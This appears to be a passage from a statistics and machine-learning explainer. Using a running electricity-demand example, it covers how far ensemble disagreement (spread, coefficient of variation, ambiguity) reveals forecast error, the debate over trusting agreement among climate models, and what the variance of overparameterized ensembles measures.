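Five members are often too few to enforce a limit on the coefficient. Suppose a user rejects every prediction with a coefficient above 20 per cent, and a very large ensemble would give 25 per cent for some input. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, an ensemble of five will give less than 20 per cent a little more than a third of the time, and the user will accept the prediction. With twenty members this happens about one time in eight. A coefficient from five members is also about 6 per cent too low on average, but this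 does not affect comparisons between inputs as long as the number of members stays the same.

A single member far from the others can dominate the result. On day C, with forecasts of 92, 93, 94, 95 and 126 GWh, the coefficient is 14.6 per cent. Without the last member it would be 1.4 per cent. Arachchige and colleagues analyse this with the influence function, which measures how much an estimate changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a point x. For a distribution with mean μ, standard deviation σ and coefficient c, it is

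$$c\left[\frac{(x-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{x-\mu}{\mu}\right].$$

The squared term grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. The last term makes the effect asymmetric, because a high value also raises the mean and a low value lowers it. If four members predict 100 GWh and the fifth predicts 150, the coefficient is 20.3 per cent. If the fifth predicts 50, the standard deviation is the same but the coefficient is 24.8 per cent.

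### Alternatives to the coefficient

The simplest alternative is the plain spread. It is valid for negative predictions, means near zero and temperatures in Celsius, and it is the natural choice when absolute errors matter. But a user who monitors several quantities needs a separate limit for each.

If relative errors matter and all predictions are positive, the standard deviation of the predictions' logarithms is an alternative to the coefficient. The two are nearly equal when disagreement is small, and the alternative gives 0.016 on day A and 0.148 on day B. They differ when disagreement is large. If the predictions are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, and those logarithms have standard deviation v, the coefficient is √(exp(v²) − 1). This is 0.20 for v = 0.2, but 1.3 for v = 1 and 7.3 for v = 2. On a logarithmic scale, half and double a value are equally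 far from it, which suits quantities such as river flow that can vary by large factors. However, the logarithm of zero is undefined, and tiny predictions have a large effect on the result. If four members predict a flow of 10 and the fifth predicts 0.01, the coefficient is 0.56 but the standard deviation of the logarithms is 3.1.

Robust measures reduce the influence of outlying members by using quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The quartile coefficient of dispersion is (Q₃ − Q₁)/(Q₃ + Q₁), where Q₁ is the lower quartile and Q₃ the upper. Arachchige and colleagues trace it to a 1929 proposal by Lovitt and Holtzclaw. They also study two other versions, which they scale to match the ordinary coefficient for normal data. One is 0.75 times the distance between the quartiles, divided by the median. The other is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation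 (the median distance of the data from their median), divided by the median.

With five members, the quartiles are usually the second and fourth values, so the quartile coefficient ignores the lowest and highest predictions. On day C it is 1.1 per cent, almost the same as on day A. Ignoring the extremes helps if the member that predicts 126 GWh is faulty, but it hides the only warning if that member is right.

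Robust measures can also give very different results from one another. On day D, three members predict about 90 GWh and two predict 116. The version based on the interquartile range gives 22.5 per cent, while the one based on the median absolute deviation gives 1.6 per cent, because three of the five members lie within 1 GWh of the median and the other two have no effect on the result. These measures suit a laboratory with fifty measurements, a few of them faulty, but they are risky for an ensemble of five, where the outlying members may be right.

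Kvålseth's alternative, the second-order coefficient of variation, deals with the lack of an upper limit. It divides the standard deviation, with n as the divisor, by the root mean square of the predictions instead of their mean:

$$V_2=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2}{\sum_m f_m^2}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}.$$

Kvålseth's V₂ always lies between 0 and 1 and is undefined only if every prediction is zero. For the predictions −1, 0 and 2, it is 0.97. This makes it easier to read than the ordinary coefficient c, but it does not correct a misleading ranking. V₂ rises whenever c rises, so both put inputs in the same order, and inputs with a mean prediction near zero still rank highest.

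Kumar and colleagues divided the spread by a constant instead of the ensemble mean. The constant was the average spread of their five networks over the cases in a validation set, which is data held out from training. A new case's score is its spread divided by this constant, so a score of 1 means typical disagreement. They treated cases scoring above 2.0 as outside the range of the training data, and advised conservative control or an independent check for scores above 2.5.

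This score has no units and doesn't depend on where the scale puts its zero. Forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 °C with an average validation spread of 0.5 °C give a score of 2 in Celsius, Fahrenheit or kelvin. However, the score ranks inputs exactly as the plain spread does, so a spread of 25 per second gives the same score whether the predicted growth rate is 30 or 1,000 per second. The score also depends on the validation set, because a set with many unusual cases has a high average spread, and fewer new cases then reach the limit.

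The following table applies these measures to the examples, assuming an average validation spread of 4 GWh:

| | Forecasts (GWh) | Spread (GWh) | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of logarithms | Quartile coefficient | Spread ÷ validation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day A | 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.016 | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| Day B | 80, 95, 100, 105, 120 | 14.6 | 14.6% | 0.148 | 5.0% | 3.6 |
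| Day C | 92, 93, 94, 95, 126 | 14.6 | 14.6% | 0.134 | 1.1% | 3.6 |
| Day D | 89, 89, 90, 116, 116 | 14.6 | 14.6% | 0.143 | 13.2% | 3.6 |
| Village | 8, 10, 12 | 2.0 | 20% | 0.203 | 10% | 0.5 |
| City | 980, 1,000, 1,020 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.020 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| Net demand | −1, 0, 2 | 1.5 | 458% | undefined | 300% | 0.4 |

The net demand forecasts have the highest coefficient of variation in the table but the lowest spread. A limit of 2.5 on the last column would flag days B, C and D and the city, while a limit of 20 per cent on the coefficient would flag only the net demand, with the village exactly at the limit. The supplier with the fixed penalty needs the last column or the plain spread. The engineer who adds a percentage margin needs the coefficient or the logarithms, but should not use either for net demand.

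### Other statistics with the same name

Some researchers use "coefficient of variation" for a statistic that describes a whole test set. It measures how much the predicted uncertainty varies from one input to another. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, define it for T inputs with predicted standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_T and average μ_σ as

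$$c_v=\frac{1}{\mu_\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\sigma_t-\mu_\sigma)^2}.$$

Days A and B have spreads of 1.6 and 14.6 GWh. These have a mean of 8.1 and a standard deviation of 9.2, so this statistic is 114 per cent for the two days together. It does not describe either day alone. A low coefficient of variation for one input means that the members agree, whereas Levi and colleagues want their statistic to be high. Their c_v is zero when a model gives every prediction the same uncertainty, so that its uncertainties do not help to tell good predictions from bad ones.

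A high coefficient of variation is not by itself a sign of quality, because uncertainties that vary a lot are useful only if they rise and fall with the errors. Grogan and colleagues tabulated the coefficient for five methods on inputs outside the training range. In one of their two tests, the method with the highest coefficient, 3.3, also had the largest root mean square error, 0.082. The most accurate method had a coefficient of 1.5 and an error of 0.028.

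Weather forecasters also use this statistic and call it the "coefficient of variation of spread". Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann (2003), in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*, computed it for ensemble forecasts at London Heathrow. In the raw forecasts, the variation in the spread was 20 to 55 per cent of its average, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. After the researchers adjusted the spread to match past errors, the variation was only 5 to 20 per cent.

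The adjustment replaces the spread s with γ + δs, where γ and δ are constants fitted to past forecasts. Suppose the raw spread averages 2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, which is 40 per cent of the average. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the adjusted spread still averages 2 °C, but its standard deviation falls to 0.4 °C, or 20 per cent. In *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, Jewson explains that if the spread hardly varies compared with its average, a forecaster loses little by assuming the same uncertainty every day, even if the spread is perfectly correlated with the size of the errors. Using Celsius doesn't distort this percentage, because a spread of zero degrees means the same on every temperature scale.

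Modellers also use "coefficient of variation" for a model's root mean square error divided by the mean of the true values, often written CV(RMSE). If the actual demand was 103 GWh on day A and 90 GWh on day B, the errors of the ensemble mean were 3 and 10 GWh. The root mean square error is 7.4 GWh and the mean demand is 96.5 GWh, so the ratio is 7.7 per cent. CV(RMSE) measures accuracy rather than disagreement, and it can be computed only once the true values are known. Like the ensemble's coefficient, it is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero or the scale has no true zero.

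## What disagreement proves about error, and what agreement does not

The spread and the coefficient of variation are calculated without the true value, but Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact equation relating disagreement to error. Large disagreement proves that the members' average error is large, but not that the ensemble mean is wrong. Close agreement proves almost nothing about the error of the members or the mean.

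### The ambiguity identity

Krogh and Vedelsby measured disagreement by the average squared distance of the members from the ensemble mean, which they called the ambiguity:

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The ambiguity is the square of the spread, except that the divisor is M instead of M − 1. In the demand example, where M is five, the ambiguity is 2 GWh² on day A and 170 GWh² on day B.

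The derivation starts from the error of a single member. Adding and subtracting the ensemble mean splits this error into two parts:

$$f_m-y=(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(f_m-y)^2=(f_m-\bar f)^2+2(f_m-\bar f)(\bar f-y)+(\bar f-y)^2.$$

The next step is to average over the members. The average of (f_m − f̄)² is the ambiguity. The term (f̄ − y)² is the same for every member, so averaging does not change it. In the product term, f̄ − y is also the same for every member, which leaves only f_m − f̄ to average. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the product term vanishes. The result, after rearranging, is

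$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble mean}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2}_{\text{average member}}-\underbrace{a(x)}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

*A detailed derivation of the relationship between generalization error and ambiguity* (Zenobi, 1999) is a four-page technical report on these steps. Krogh and Vedelsby's version allows the members to have different weights, as long as the weights are positive and add up to one. They took y to be the value of a noise-free function, but the algebra works for any number, including a noisy demand figure.

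The ambiguity does not depend on y. Whatever the demand on day B turns out to be, the members' average squared error will therefore exceed the squared error of the ensemble mean by exactly 170:

| | True demand (GWh) | Squared error of the ensemble mean | Members' average squared error | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day A | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Day A | 130 | 900 | 902 | 2 |
| Day B | 100 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
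| Day B | 130 | 900 | 1,070 | 170 |

Krogh and Vedelsby's "We want the networks to disagree!" is advice for building an ensemble. Because the identity subtracts disagreement from the members' average error, the ensemble mean improves if a developer can make the members more different without making them individually worse. A user looking at one day's forecasts doesn't know the members' average error on that day, and it may be high precisely because they disagree. In the table, the ensemble mean has the same error on both days whenever the true demand is the same. The identity alone gives no reason to think that day B's forecast is better or worse than day A's.

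Because the ambiguity is never negative, the squared error of the ensemble mean is never larger than the members' average squared error, but it can be larger than the best member's. If demand on day B is 120 GWh, member 5 is exactly right, while the ensemble mean has a squared error of 400 and the members' squared errors average 570.

The identity also holds for averages over many inputs, so developers can use it to estimate an ensemble's error. They can compute the average ambiguity from inputs without known targets and estimate the members' errors from data that each member did not train on. Krogh and Vedelsby tried this with five small networks that learned a square wave from 200 random examples, with some examples held out from each network's training. The estimate agreed well with the ensemble's error on 1,000 new inputs. For example, if a demand ensemble's members have an average squared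 error of 40 on held-out days and the average ambiguity is 15, the ensemble's average squared error should be about 25. Because this figure is an average over days, it does not help identify the days with large errors.

### A lower bound on the members' errors

A squared error cannot be negative, so the identity implies that

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2\;\ge\;a(x).$$

So the ambiguity is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. Whatever the demand turns out to be, the members' root-mean-square error is at least √170, or 13.0 GWh, on day B and at least 1.4 GWh on day A.

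The bound applies to the members' errors, but the user relies on their mean. If the demand on day B is 100 GWh, the members' average squared error is 170, but the ensemble mean is exactly right because the high and low forecasts cancel. Low ambiguity also does not necessarily mean low error, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out. If the demand on day A is 130 GWh, all five members are between 28 and 32 GWh too low, and the squared error of the ensemble mean is 900. The bound of 2 still holds but is far too low to be useful.

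The guarantee matters most to someone who plans to use a single member, for example to avoid running all five. On day B, the forecasts of 80 and 120 GWh are 40 GWh apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 20 GWh or more, which is a stronger conclusion than the bound itself provides.

The bound can also be written with the coefficient of variation. The square root of the ambiguity is the standard deviation with divisor M, so if c(x) uses that divisor too,

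$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2}\;\ge\;c(x)\,|\bar f(x)|.$$

A coefficient computed with the divisor M − 1 must first be multiplied by √((M − 1)/M), which is 0.89 for five members. This reduces Day B's coefficient from 14.6 to 13.0 per cent, which for the ensemble mean of 100 GWh is 13.0 GWh, as before.

A coefficient above the chosen limit therefore guarantees a minimum error, but the members can still have errors of any size when the coefficient is lower. Harispe and colleagues set their limit at 20 per cent for an ensemble of twenty networks. Above that limit, the members' root-mean-square error must be more than 19 per cent of the ensemble mean, whichever divisor the user chooses for the standard deviation.

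The guaranteed error is a percentage of the ensemble mean rather than of the true value, so when the mean is close to zero, a large coefficient may guarantee only a small error in gigawatt-hours. The net demand forecasts of −1, 0 and 2 GWh have a coefficient of about 460 per cent, but their mean is 0.33 GWh, so the guaranteed minimum error is 1.2 GWh.

The identity is exact only for squared error. Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020) derived a version with a remainder for all smooth error measures in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*. The remainder is zero for squared error because the third derivative of a square is zero. For the negative log-likelihood, a common measure for classifiers, it can grow without limit as the probability a model gives the correct category approaches zero. Absolute error is not smooth, but it also has a lower bound. The average distance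 from a set of numbers is smallest at their median, so the members' average absolute error is at least their average distance from the median forecast, which is 1.2 GWh on day A and 10 GWh on day B.

### From agreement to trust

Users who trust a forecast because the members agree on it usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Members give different answers where training data are scarce, because nothing there forces them towards the same answer.
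2. Members that give the same answer have each found the right one, because there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right.
3. Agreement is therefore a reason to trust the ensemble mean.

Splitting each member's error into two parts makes it possible to test these steps. Let b(x) be the shared error, which is the same for all members, and let d_m(x) be the individual error of member m:

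$$f_m(x)=y+b(x)+d_m(x).$$

If b is the error of the ensemble mean, f̄ − y, then the individual errors d_m are the members' deviations from that mean and add up to zero. On day A with a true demand of 130 GWh, the shared error is −30 GWh and the individual errors are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The difference between two members is

$$f_i-f_j=(y+b+d_i)-(y+b+d_j)=d_i-d_j.$$

Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels both the true value and the error the members share. Every measure that depends only on these differences, including the spread, the ambiguity and agreement within a tolerance, is therefore the same whether the shared error is 0 or 30 GWh. The shared error affects the coefficient of variation only through its denominator, the mean prediction. Random fluctuations in the target are also part of the shared error, because they make every member miss by the same amount.

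The spread does reveal one part of the error of the ensemble mean. A developer who trained five new members in the same way would get a slightly different mean, because the individual errors of so few members do not cancel completely. Suppose the members are independent draws whose predictions have variance v and whose average, over very many draws, would miss the truth by B. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then

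$$B^2+\frac{v}{M}.$$

On day B, the estimate of v is 212.5, so the second term is 42.5, which corresponds to an error of about 6.5 GWh. On day A, the corresponding error is 0.7 GWh. With a hundred members and the same spread, day B's figure would fall to 1.5 GWh, but the term B would stay the same. The spread doesn't indicate the size of B unless B tends to be large on the same days as v.

#### Do members differ wherever data are scarce?

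Krogh and Vedelsby's bound implies that if the members all fit a training example closely, their ambiguity there is also small, because it cannot exceed their average squared error. For example, if the members' root-mean-square error on a recorded day is 3 GWh, the square root of the ambiguity on that day is at most 3 GWh. An input with large ambiguity therefore cannot be very close to a training example that all members have learned well.

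Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose training data. They started with one example of the square wave and repeatedly added the input with the largest ambiguity among 800 random ones. The ensemble's error was significantly lower than when they added random examples.

Strong disagreement marks an unfamiliar input, but trusting a prediction because the models agree requires the converse, that an unfamiliar input always causes disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby describe how this fails. Strongly biased networks all learn nearly the same function, so they agree even outside the training set. Suppose five demand models all extend the same straight line from mild winter days to a record frost. They may agree on 100 GWh to within 2 GWh, while electric heaters push actual demand to 130 GWh.

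#### Does agreement mean that the members are right?

The idea that agreeing ensemble members must be right comes from problems with a fixed list of answers. Students who guess independently on a test with many options will rarely pick the same wrong one. In regression, however, close agreement between independent predictions is a coincidence even when the predictions are centred on the truth.

Suppose the five members have no shared error and their individual errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 GWh. All five forecasts fall within 4 GWh of each other about once in 700 days. The ensemble mean is no more accurate on those days than on others, because the mean of independent normal draws is independent of their standard deviation. Its typical error is 10/√5, or 4.5 GWh, whether the forecasts span 4 GWh or 40 GWh.

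Agreement is informative only if the size of the errors varies from day to day. Close agreement then suggests that the individual errors are small that day, but whether the shared error is also small on those days has to be tested on past data. Krogh and Vedelsby plotted the square wave and found that the correlation between error and ambiguity was "quite strong, although not perfect".

Without such tests, the identity still implies that when the ambiguity is small, the ensemble mean is about as accurate as a typical member. On day A with a demand of 130 GWh, the members' root-mean-square error is 30.03 GWh and the error of the ensemble mean is 30 GWh. Agreement therefore justifies trusting the ensemble about as much as a single member, given that member's accuracy on similar inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks contain no more information than one.

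### The debate over climate models

Philosophers of science have argued about the same inference in climate research, where nobody can yet check a forecast for the 2090s. Climate models simulate the atmosphere and oceans from physical equations instead of learning from examples, but researchers often compare many of them in the same way. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015) cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on agreement between models to inspire confidence in their results.

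In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) examined whether agreement among climate models makes a hypothesis likely to be true, whether it should significantly increase scientists' confidence, and whether it makes their evidence more secure. An agreed result is likely to be true if the ensemble probably includes at least one model that is adequate for the question. Condorcet's jury theorem offers another argument, since it shows that a majority of many independent voters is almost certainly right if each voter is better than chance. Parker concluded that scientists could not show that today's climate models meet the conditions for any of these arguments. Climate ensembles consist of the models that research groups happen to have built, which share simplifications and leave out some of the same processes.

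Parker's condition about an adequate model has an exact counterpart in regression. Suppose that at least one member is within δ of the truth and that no member is further than r from the ensemble mean. The distance from the mean to the truth is at most the distance from the mean to that member plus the distance from that member to the truth, so

$$|\bar f-y|\le r+\delta.$$

If at least one member is within δ = 5 GWh of the actual demand, the error of the ensemble mean is at most 7 GWh on day A and 25 GWh on day B. Under this assumption, agreement guarantees a small error. The user does not need to know which member is accurate, but needs a reason to believe that one of them is. If the demand on day A is 130 GWh, the closest member is off by 28 GWh and the assumption is false, even though the forecasts are the same.

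#### Yes-or-no questions and ranges

Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement can still be evidence when models share flaws. He distinguishes yes-or-no questions from questions about a range. For example, it is a yes-or-no question whether climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. If all the models give a value inside that range, they support a "yes" unless they are worse than a coin flip at answering the question. He argues that simplifications are usually a reason to expect larger errors, but not a reason to expect models to favor the wrong answer.

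Dethier illustrates this with ten weak models. Each is 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. He then assumes that, if the hypothesis is false, shared flaws make agreement five times as likely as it would be among independent models, which reduces the factor to about 12. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 92 per cent confident in the hypothesis.

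The result depends heavily on the factor of five, which Dethier regards as pessimistic. Ten copies of one model would multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, because the last nine add no evidence. In Dethier's formula, that is a penalty of about 38 instead of 5. An ensemble of networks that differ only in their random seeds may be closer to ten copies than to ten weakly related models.

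Dethier accepts that agreement is of little use for questions about a range. Models whose estimates all lie between 1.5 and 4.5 °C also all lie between 1 and 5 °C, so their agreement is no reason to prefer one range over the other. Regression users have the same problem when they choose a tolerance. Ensemble members that agree within 5 GWh also agree within 10 GWh, so a power buyer cannot use their agreement to decide how wide the margin should be.

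Dethier describes an exception in the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole. Perrin knew roughly how large the error of each of his measurement methods could be, so he could check whether one range of values was compatible with all of them. Scientists don't have this knowledge about the errors of individual climate models. Dethier expects statistical methods that use the distribution of the models' results to be more informative than agreement alone.

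#### Independent witnesses and rehearsed ones

Another defence of agreement, by the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, is that it can rule out other explanations for a result. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that living pollen moved by itself. Seeing the same motion in inorganic particles ruled this out and supported the theory that molecules were pushing the grains. Eric Winsberg applied the idea to climate models, arguing that agreement between models that represent clouds differently rules out one particular representation as the source of the result.

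Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this defence fails for models with incompatible assumptions, and illustrates this with two groups of murder witnesses. In room A, exactly one person saw the murder, and the investigator has no reason to suspect collusion. Each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the true witness is among those who have spoken, so confidence in that suspect should rise. In room B, either everyone saw the murder or no one did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so statements after the first add no evidence.

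Neither room fits Schupbach's account. In room A, having seen the murder cannot be the reason two people are both right, and in room B no explanation predicts that the second person will give a different answer. Harris concludes that agreement in cases like room A counts as evidence because it raises the probability that at least one source is right, not because anyone can explain the agreement.

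Ensembles can resemble either room. Five members with the same inputs, data and architecture are likely to succeed or fail together, as in room B. Members with different algorithms and inputs are closer to room A, but only if one of them is accurate, which the investigator in Harris's example knows. Harris warns that without knowing how well the ensemble covers the plausible models, it is hard to say whether adding more models should increase confidence.

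Lloyd defends agreement in combination with other evidence. In one of her examples, 58 simulations from 14 climate models that include greenhouse gases all reproduced the warming of the late twentieth century. She argues that this supports the models' shared explanation, that greenhouse gases caused the warming, because observations and experiments also support the physics of how the gases absorb heat and many of the models' other assumptions. Her argument is about explaining past warming, not trusting a forecast merely because several models produce it.

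A neural network trained on past demand data usually has no comparable physical evidence to support it. The main evidence for it is its accuracy on days it did not train on, and that evidence is weakest for kinds of day missing from the record.

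## What makes members disagree, and the errors they share

Members can disagree only because of what the developer varied between them. Anything the developer kept the same can cause an error that the members share, so how the developer builds the ensemble determines which errors its spread can reveal.

### What each way of building an ensemble varies

Changing the random seed makes neural networks differ because many sets of weights fit the same data almost equally well, and the seed affects which of them training reaches. By contrast, an ordinary linear regression with more data than coefficients normally has only one best fit, so five copies with different seeds make the same predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

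The bootstrap, the usual way to resample the data, draws as many examples as the original data set contains, with replacement, so each member misses about 37 per cent of the examples. If the record contains a single day of severe heat, about two members in five are trained without it, and their forecasts for the next such day may differ from the others'. The spread then shows that the forecast depends on one day of data.

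Members trained on different features can disagree when inputs that usually move together don't. On a cold day in June, a member that relies on the calendar and one that relies on temperature will forecast different demand. Members from different model families differ most outside the range of the training data. In a record frost, a linear model extends the trend between cold and demand, while a random forest averages past demand figures and so cannot forecast more than the highest demand it trained on.

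Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Point Estimate*, measured the effect of three sources separately. They trained 100 neural networks for each combination of random starting weights, random data order and leaving out a different hundredth of the data. One task was to predict film ratings from 1 to 5, and the other was to predict the probability that a user clicks on an advertisement. The table gives the average spread and coefficient of variation over the test cases:

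| What varied | Film ratings: spread | Film ratings: coefficient | Ad clicks: spread | Ad clicks: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.195 | 5.8% | 0.030 | 16.3% |
| Data order | 0.143 | 4.4% | 0.036 | 20.7% |
| Data left out | 0.149 | 4.5% | 0.039 | 22.9% |
| All three | 0.201 | 6.1% | 0.041 | 23.6% |

The ad networks have the smaller spread but the larger coefficient, because click probabilities are small numbers. Starting weights mattered most for the ratings and least for the clicks, so a developer cannot assume that the same source always matters most. The effects of the sources overlap. If they were independent, their variances would add, and the spread for film ratings would be about 0.28 instead of 0.20. The sources also mostly cause disagreement on the same cases. The correlation between the spreads from any two combinations was at least about 0.7 for the ratings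 and 0.92 for the clicks.

With all three sources, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean for film ratings was 0.746, and the average ambiguity was about 0.045. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the members' average squared error was therefore about 0.79, and disagreement accounts for less than 6 per cent of it. The rest is error that all hundred networks share, including the part of people's ratings that no model could predict.

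Leaving out one hundredth of the data changes the sample only slightly, so the experiment may understate the effect of a limited sample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that randomness in training causes more variation than data sampling does across several deep-learning tasks. The spread from different seeds is therefore a poor substitute for a standard error, which describes how much an estimate would change with a new sample.

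### What none of them varies

Every bootstrap sample comes from the same record. If the record contains no severe frost, none of the samples does. Giving members different features has the same limit, since a developer can only use columns that someone recorded. If a data centre that uses 5 GWh a day opens after the training data ends, and no input describes it, every member will forecast 5 GWh a day too little.

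Faulty targets are harder to notice. Suppose a meter has always under-recorded one district by 3 GWh. Neural networks, forests and linear models will all learn the low figures, and tests on held-out days will not reveal the error because those readings are also too low. Random recording errors do less harm because they partly cancel and each bootstrap sample contains a different selection of them.

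The effect of shared error on the spread follows from a simple formula. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study models that grade text, but their algebra applies to any ensemble. Suppose each of M members has errors that average zero over the inputs and have variance σ², and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error of the ensemble mean and the ambiguity are then, on average,

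$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1M+\frac{M-1}{M}\rho\Bigr),\qquad \mathbb{E}[a]=\sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}(1-\rho).$$

The two always add up to σ², so more of one means less of the other. For five members whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 GWh, the square roots are:

| Correlation between members' errors | Typical disagreement (GWh) | Typical error of the ensemble mean (GWh) | Equivalent number of independent members |
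|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The last column is M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, it never exceeds 2, however many members the developer adds. A user who compared these three ensembles by their spread alone would pick the one with the largest error.

A shared architecture can also make the members' predictions similar. Graph neural networks predict a value for each point of a network, such as the traffic speed at each place on a road map, by repeatedly mixing information from neighbouring points. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained five of these models on traffic speeds with different seeds. The ensemble's root-mean-square error was 13.6, against 16.4 for a constant prediction. But its negative log-likelihood, which also penalises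 overconfidence, was worse than the constant's, at 2.39 against 1.37. Its predicted uncertainty was low almost everywhere, even far from the roads with training data.

The five networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues trace this to the smoothing that the architecture performs. Consider how far one member's prediction is from the ensemble mean at each point. This deviation is close to zero at the training points, because all members fit the data there, and smoothing keeps it from changing much between neighbours. Suppose a road has n steps from a midpoint to a training point on either side. For the deviation to reach d at the midpoint, the squared changes along the road must add up to at least 2d²/n. If smoothing limits that sum to B, then

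$$d\le\sqrt{Bn/2}.$$

With B = 4 and n = 8, no member can be more than 4 units from the ensemble mean at the midpoint. This limit does not depend on the true speed, which could be 30 units from that mean. The paper's general bound works the same way for any network of points. It assumes that predictions are smooth and fit the training data, and it does not describe the training process.

### Ensembles of very large models

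Many modern neural networks have more parameters than training examples and can reproduce every training target exactly. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, worked out what the variance among such models measures. They used a simplified model, the random-feature regressor:

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x).$$

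Each feature φ is a function of the input with a randomly drawn setting ω. A common choice, called ReLU, is max(0, ω·x), which is zero on one side of a random boundary and rises linearly on the other. Training changes only the weights θ. If there are more features D than data points N, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the regressor uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the same solution if all weights start at zero. The members of an ensemble are trained on the same data and differ only in their random features.

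Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single model with infinitely many features, at every input. The ensemble mean of a very large ensemble is therefore what one member would predict if it could grow without limit. Write h_∞ for that infinitely large model. Because it is also the average of the members, the variance among them is

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\bigr],$$

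which is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if its capacity became infinite.

If the five forecasts for day B came from such models, a spread of 14.6 GWh would be the typical distance between one member's forecast and that of a vastly larger model trained on the same days. On day A, a spread of 1.6 GWh would mean that a larger model would hardly change the forecast. The spread would not measure the distance to the actual demand, because if the record contains no severe frost, the larger model has not been trained on one either.

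The theorem also suggests that an ensemble is no more accurate than one big model. An ensemble of five members with 1,000 features each has the same expected prediction as a single model with 5,000 features. The variance of an ensemble mean is inversely proportional to the number of members, and the variance of a single model is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features, so both have about a fifth of one member's variance. When models have fewer features than data points, however, averaging smooths the predictions in a way that a larger model does not reproduce.

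#### The case of Gaussian features

Under one extra assumption the variance does have a conventional meaning. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that treats the unknown function as a random draw and calculates how uncertain its value is at each input, given the data. That uncertainty, the posterior variance, is small near the training points and grows away from them. If the features' values follow a normal distribution at any set of inputs, the variance among the members is

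$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1},$$

where r²(x) is the posterior variance of the corresponding Gaussian process and ‖h_∞‖ is a measure of how complicated the fitted function is. Only r² depends on the input, so the members' spread ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does.

The size of the spread is still arbitrary. With N = 100 training days, D − N − 1 is 100 for members with D = 201 features and 1,000 for members with D = 1,101. The spread among the larger members is about a third of the spread among the smaller ones on every day, although the data and the Gaussian process's uncertainty are the same.

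The ranking also fails for realistic features. The formula requires that a feature's values at the training points give no information about its value at a new input beyond what their correlations imply. With ReLU features and more training points than input variables, knowing ω·x at the training points is enough to determine ω, and therefore the feature's value at every other input. As a result, the variance depends on the input in a second, more complicated way. In an experiment with six training points and 200 ReLU features per member, the variance among the members and the posterior variance had clearly different shapes across the range of inputs. Taking new measurements where the members disagree most would therefore not place them where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.

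#### From random features to trained networks

Trained networks adjust their features and random-feature models do not, and Dern and colleagues say that random features cannot fully explain neural networks. They checked some of their results on networks that predict Californian house prices. Ensembles of small networks gave different predictions from one very large network. The difference shrank once each member had more parameters than there were training examples (12,000), though less sharply than for random features. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had similar errors. These tests support the equivalence between ensembles and larger models, but the theorem about variance is exact only for the simplified random-feature model.

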